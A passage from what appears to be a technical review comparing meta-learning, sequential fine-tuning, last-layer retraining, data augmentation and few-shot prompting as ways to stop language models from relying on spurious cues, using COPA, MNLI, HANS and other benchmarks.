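The two training sets differ in their proportions. A mix of 450 ordinary and 100 debiased questions keeps most of the cues, which help on easy questions. But RoBERTa-base scored no more than 80% on the easy questions with either dataset, so a mix would probably fall well short of the 87.9% from meta-learning. Something else seems to have helped this model, perhaps the trial steps, the training schedule or chance. For Commonsense Explanation, no baseline was trained on the 576 questions of the debiased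 set, so the information in them could account for the whole gain.

### Training directly on the trusted examples

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, ran the missing comparison for a related problem, *weak supervision*, in which simple rules label the training data. A rule might label every film review that contains "talented" as positive. Many of the labels are wrong, so researchers usually also have a small set of trusted examples, which they call clean. Zhu and colleagues used eight English datasets and RoBERTa-base, one of the two models in the 2021 study, and averaged their results over five runs.

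They first gave each method the full clean validation set, which ranged from fewer than 200 examples to 12,000. Six specialized methods used these examples to choose settings, and three also used them for meta-learning, including Meta-Weight-Net and the 2018 method that computes new example weights for each batch. A seventh model ignored the weakly labeled data and trained only on the clean examples. It beat all six in every case but one, even though it used the same settings on every dataset and no early stopping.

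The next experiments used much smaller clean sets of 5 to 50 examples per class, or 50 to 500 sentences for the two datasets where the task is to mark names. With two classes, 50 examples per class makes 100 in total, the size of the debiased set for COPA. With the fewest examples, the best specialized method, COSINE, did better than direct training. COSINE lets a model learn from its own predictions and uses the clean examples only to choose settings. Direct training caught up at 10 to 20 examples per class on most of the classification datasets. On one of the two name-marking datasets, direct training needed about 400 sentences to catch up, only 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences.

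Zhu and colleagues got better results still with sequential fine-tuning, training RoBERTa on the weakly labeled data in the ordinary way and then on the clean examples. This matched or beat example weighting and COSINE on all eight datasets, even when those methods also got a final round of training on the clean examples. Example weighting gained the least from that extra round and got worse on two datasets, perhaps because it had already learned most of what it could from the clean examples. Example weighting was also slow, taking two hours on the largest news dataset, compared with 12 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

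Zhu and colleagues tried joint training in two ways, by adding the clean examples to the weakly labeled ones and by filling half of every batch with clean examples. Sequential fine-tuning beat both in most cases, sometimes by a large margin, so it is the more demanding control for COPA.

In the same study, when the validation labels came from the same rules as the training labels, every method barely improved on the rules themselves, and choosing settings this way worked no better than picking them at random. The 2021 study chose the settings for its COPA baselines on validation data that contained the usual cues. A baseline might therefore have done better if it had used the 100 debiased questions to choose among its 480 combinations of settings, even without training on those questions.

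Zhu and colleagues did not include Stochastic-Update Meta-Learning (2021) in their comparison, and one of their main criticisms does not apply to it. They object to using clean examples only to guide training on other data, when a model could be trained on those examples directly. Stochastic-Update Meta-Learning already takes its lasting updates from the debiased questions. However, the results of the comparison raise doubt about whether its trial steps add anything that an ordinary first stage of training would not.

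### How often the clean examples should contradict the rules

To find out why sequential fine-tuning works, Zhu and colleagues varied the *agreement ratio*, the share of clean examples whose correct label matches the label from the rules. The model learns little about where the rules fail from an example on which the two labels agree. The best ratio was about 50%, and accuracy fell considerably above 70%. Results were still decent on most datasets at a ratio of zero, where the rules are wrong about every clean example. The agreement ratio of a random sample is roughly the accuracy of the rules, which ranged from 55% to 81% on the six classification datasets, so a random sample would often be far from the best ratio.

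Mirrored pairs are close to this optimum by design, since a model that ignores the premise gets half of the questions right. The answer-only model should agree with about 60% of the debiased set for Commonsense Explanation, which has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, compared with about 82% of a random sample from that dataset. If the finding carries over from rules to cues, both debiased sets had a good mix of examples for plain sequential fine-tuning, so it is more regrettable that the 2021 study did not include that method.

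It may not carry over fully, because a wrong label differs from a cue. In the two-weight model from the earlier sections, if a rule labels every example by its cue, the input $(1, 1)$ gets the label 1 and $(1, -1)$ gets −1. The only weights that fit both are $(0, 1)$, which use the cue alone, so further training on these data makes the model worse. If the dataset has a cue but correct labels, $(1, -1)$ has the label 1, and the only weights that fit both inputs are $(1, 0)$. Further training then helps, provided that the dataset contains some examples that break the cue.

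Ordinary COPA questions have correct labels, so they are more reliable than weakly labeled data. Zhu and colleagues found that once they had 50 clean examples per class, the weakly labeled data improved accuracy by less than one point on six of the eight datasets. COPA's 450 ordinary questions will probably help more than that. The comparison between example weighting and sequential fine-tuning is more likely to hold for cues, since correct labels should improve the first stage of sequential fine-tuning.

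### Retraining only the last layer

Sequential fine-tuning takes less compute when it changes only the last layer of a trained network, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a model in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset in which the cue doesn't predict the label. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the second stage is only a logistic regression.

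It works because ordinary training often teaches a network the real features as well as the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. On test images, its accuracy was 38.4% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, its worst accuracy rose to 94%. The network could recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight.

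They also tested BERT on two language datasets. In the version of MNLI they used, negation words in the second sentence tend to occur with the contradiction label. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, mentions of identity groups are correlated with toxicity. The table gives accuracy in percent. Group DRO again needs group labels for the training data.

| Training | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
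|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| New last layer | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

Fitting a new last layer worked about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments and achieved most of Group DRO's gain on MNLI. However, the datasets used to fit the layer were larger than COPA's debiased set. Even for the bird photographs, where the smallest validation group has 133 images, the balanced set could contain 532. The method also lowered average accuracy on CivilComments by five points, whereas the 2021 study reported gains on both easy and hard questions.

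In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied whether the benefit of last-layer retraining comes from the two-stage procedure or from the data. Earlier work had found some benefit even when the second dataset seemed no better balanced than the first. Hill and colleagues first suspected that a network's features become too uniform on the examples it trained on, so that fitting the last layer on fresh examples would give a fairer classifier. Their measurements did not support this.

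Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of cue-breaking to cue-following examples separately in the two stages, from 1 in 20 to equal numbers, while keeping the amount of data constant. The ordinarily trained models also received the examples that the two-stage models used for the last layer. Retraining the last layer helped only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first. On CivilComments, the result was very close to that of ordinary training on data with the same balance. They concluded that the composition of the data explains most of the benefit. MNLI was a partial exception, since accuracy there fell as the groups approached equal size.

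The 2021 study lacks this kind of control, which was applied here to a different two-stage method. The result shows how easily the effect of a better-balanced dataset can be mistaken for the effect of a training procedure. The procedure still has a practical use, since balancing a small second dataset takes less work than balancing all the training data.

### Fine-tuning on a few challenge examples

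Sequential fine-tuning with about 100 examples has a longer history in language research, where it began as a diagnostic. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) used it to study why models fail on *challenge sets*, which researchers design to expose a weakness. They trained a model further on a few challenge examples. If the model then does well on both the challenge set and the original test, the original training data probably lacked variety. If its performance doesn't change, the weakness is probably in the model itself.

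The experiments used two models older than BERT, trained on MNLI. Two of the challenge sets targeted known cues by adding a meaningless phrase to the second sentence, either "and true is true" (to change the word overlap) or "and false is not true" (to add a negation). For cues this simple, plain fine-tuning on 100 examples of either kind was enough for one of the models to recover more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost, while keeping its accuracy on ordinary questions.

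Other challenge sets gave different results. Fine-tuning hardly helped with spelling errors. On questions about numbers, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed the whole gap, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and they found that three simple rules solved more than 80% of this challenge set. For instance, 35% of its second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". The model had probably learned cues like this one in place of those it used before.

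The same could have happened with Commonsense Explanation in 2021, because the hard questions in the outer loop and in the test were selected in a similar way.

Larger pretrained models can also lose accuracy on ordinary questions. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 100, 200 or 300 altered examples from the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a table. Accuracy rose on altered test examples but fell on the original ones. If sequential fine-tuning on COPA had the same effect, meta-learning's improvement on the easy questions would be a real advantage over sequential fine-tuning.

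### Adding a few examples to a large dataset

Joint training can avoid this loss. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, added small sets of new examples to MNLI's 297,000 training examples, fine-tuned BERT on the combined data, and tested the resulting models on HANS. The most effective new examples swapped the subject and object of a sentence. For instance, a program turned "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", which has nearly the same words but does not follow from the original.

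Adding 1,215 examples raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on HANS pairs that a model can get right only by ignoring the overlap, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions stayed at 84%. Accuracy also improved on sentence structures that the added examples did not contain, such as relative clauses, where it rose from 33% to 83%. Min and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT already represented sentence structure and only needed examples showing that the task required it. Kirichenko and colleagues later made a similar argument about image networks. Passive sentences were an exception, and accuracy on them was only 13% even after the augmentation.

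On HANS pairs with the same kind of subject-object swap as the added examples, the models scored 53% with 101 added examples and 100% with 405. But 101 examples are only 0.03% of MNLI, whereas 100 debiased questions would be 18% of the mixed COPA set, so joint training might work better on COPA with the same number of examples. However, a model learns less about any single cue from each COPA question than from program-generated examples that repeat the same swap.

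### Few-shot prompting

A model that needs very few training examples may not learn the shortcuts in them. This was the hope behind *prompt-based fine-tuning*, which turns a classification task into the fill-in-the-blank task that the model learned in pretraining. For example, to classify the review "I liked the movie", the model fills the blank in "I liked the movie. It was ___", and a word such as "good" or "terrible" determines the label. The model can then reuse its word-prediction layer instead of learning a new layer.

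Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, tested this with RoBERTa-large on COPA. They used the easy/hard split for cues in the answer choices. To find cues that link the premise to a choice, they shuffled the words within each choice, so that "She was certain she had the flu" became "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa still answered 78% of the questions correctly. They counted questions that most of their models solved after shuffling as having premise-choice cues. The table gives percent accuracy on the unshuffled questions, averaged over three runs.

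| Training questions | Easy | Hard | With premise-choice cues | Without premise-choice cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 83.0 | 55.7 |
| 32 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 53.5 |
| 100 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 87.9 | 54.2 |

When trained on 32 questions or fewer, the model did about equally well on easy and hard questions, so it had not learned the cues in the answer choices. With 100 training questions, its scores on the two differed by nearly five points. Very small training sets seem to protect against these cues, but the protection fades at about the size of the 2021 debiased set.

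The gap in the last two columns is much larger, and Kavumba and colleagues conclude that the model exploits premise-choice cues. Most of that gap was present after eight training questions, which are too few to teach the model much about COPA's peculiarities. This early gap probably reflects word associations from pretraining and the way the questions were selected. The last column contains only the questions (about 90 of the 500, judging by the averages) that similar models failed in shuffled form. The change between 8 and 100 training questions is more informative. Accuracy rose by almost five points on questions with these cues and did not rise on the others.

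The same approach failed on natural language inference. After training on 16 MNLI examples per label, the model scored 98.7% on HANS pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and 7.4% on pairs in which it does not. The 2022 study also reports 90.1% accuracy on MNLI for a model given only the second sentences, while a simpler classifier in earlier work reached 53.9%. RoBERTa-large scores about 90% when given both sentences, so the model may have received the first sentence by mistake. The HANS and COPA results do not depend on this figure.

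A small number of examples is therefore no substitute for debiased ones.

### When an inner loop beats joint training

MAML optimizes a model's performance after further training, which makes sense if the model will be trained further before use. Gao and Sener (2020), in *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning*, weigh this advantage against the difficulty of the optimization. Joint training is easier to optimize but doesn't account for the later adaptation.

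They compare how many samples each method needs to bring the size of the gradient below a small number $\epsilon$. Known guarantees for a general smooth loss require on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples for joint training and $1/\epsilon^6$ for MAML. Halving $\epsilon$ then takes 16 times as many samples for joint training and 64 times as many for MAML. MAML also has to divide its data between its inner and outer loops.

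Gao and Sener then compared the methods on eight simulated robot problems, giving both the same amount of experience. Joint training did as well as MAML or better on most. MAML did better on two, but only with larger amounts of data and at least one adaptation step on the new task. They recommend joint training when data are scarce, as they are in COPA. But their experiments involved many different tasks, while the 2021 procedure has one task and two versions of the data, so the advice applies only loosely.

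*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2022) identifies conditions under which MAML does much better than joint training. It studies linear models that take one gradient step on a new task before being tested. A task is hard if gradient descent learns it slowly. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 on an easy task and 0.2 on a hard one, and the step size is 1. Joint training weights the two solutions by curvature, so it ends a sixth of the way from the easy solution to the hard one. But a single step solves the easy task from any starting point. With enough data for that step, MAML therefore starts almost exactly at the hard solution and performs well on both tasks.

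With many tasks, MAML's advantage depends on how the solutions are arranged. Let $R$ be the distance between the average easy solution and the average hard solution, scaled for the number of dimensions, and let $r_H$ be the spread of the hard solutions. If the hard tasks are considerably harder than the easy ones, joint training has an excess error of about

$$1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H}$$

times that of MAML. The advantage is large when the hard solutions lie close together and far from the easy ones.

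A shortcut partly fits this description, because a model can learn a simple cue in a few steps, whereas the intended reasoning takes longer and leads to a different solution. But the benefit in Collins and colleagues' analysis depends on the adaptation step at test time. In their example, the starting point is good for the easy task only after that step. The 2021 models could not benefit in this way if they went straight from meta-training to the test, and if they first took more steps on ordinary data, those steps could bring back the shortcut.

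### An experiment in favor of two loops

The most favorable recent comparison comes from image recognition. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) keeps a trained network fixed except for its last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. An inner loop trains that layer on the features of some ordinary training images, rather than directly on the balanced images, and an outer loop edits those features so that the trained layer makes smaller errors on difficult validation images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

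| Dataset | New last layer | HSFM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| CelebA | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Dominoes | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| MetaShift | 72.8 | 77.2 |

The methods are within a point of each other on three datasets. MetaShift, where the model must tell cats from dogs in unfamiliar surroundings, is interesting because it has only 81 validation images. Yazdan Parast and colleagues argue that training directly on so few images is unreliable, and that their method works better because it uses them only as a guide. If so, a two-loop method would be most useful with debiased sets about as small as COPA's.

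The evidence that the gain comes from the meta-learning is thin. HSFM's lead over the simpler method on MetaShift amounts to roughly ten test images in the worst group, and the simpler method's figures come from another paper. HSFM's second stage also uses training images, while the simpler method fits a new last layer on the validation images alone. A fair control would fit a last layer on both sets of images together, which the 2021 study also lacks. HSFM's selection of difficult images played no part in the result, because the settings call for the 64 hardest images per class and MetaShift has only 34 validation images of cats and 47 of dogs, so the outer loop used all of them.

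### Whether 100 debiased questions could be enough

The strongest argument that the ordinary questions contributed something in 2021 is the small size of the debiased set. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, RoBERTa-large reached only 86.1% with 500 balanced questions. When Kavumba and colleagues trained the same model with prompts on 100 ordinary questions, it reached 81.7%. Plain training on 100 debiased questions would therefore be unlikely to reach the meta-learned model's 90.8%.

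That is puzzling because in the printed algorithm the lasting updates come entirely from those 100 questions. If the program followed that algorithm and the model was tested without further training, the trial steps must have helped a great deal, unless luck explains much of the score. This would count in favor of meta-learning, and the effect would be larger than we would expect from the gradient analysis, at least for small trial steps.

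The scores may have a more ordinary explanation. If the trial steps overwrote the model's parameters, which the paper's wording allows, the procedure was a form of joint training with two optimizers, and the "meta-learned" model would be close to the missing control. A round of ordinary fine-tuning after meta-training would also have let the model keep what it learned from the 450 ordinary questions. In either case, the reported scores would be weak evidence that the nested loops help. Running the outer updates with and without trial steps, from the same code and with several random seeds, would show whether they do. This would take little compute, since the original experiments needed only one graphics processor.
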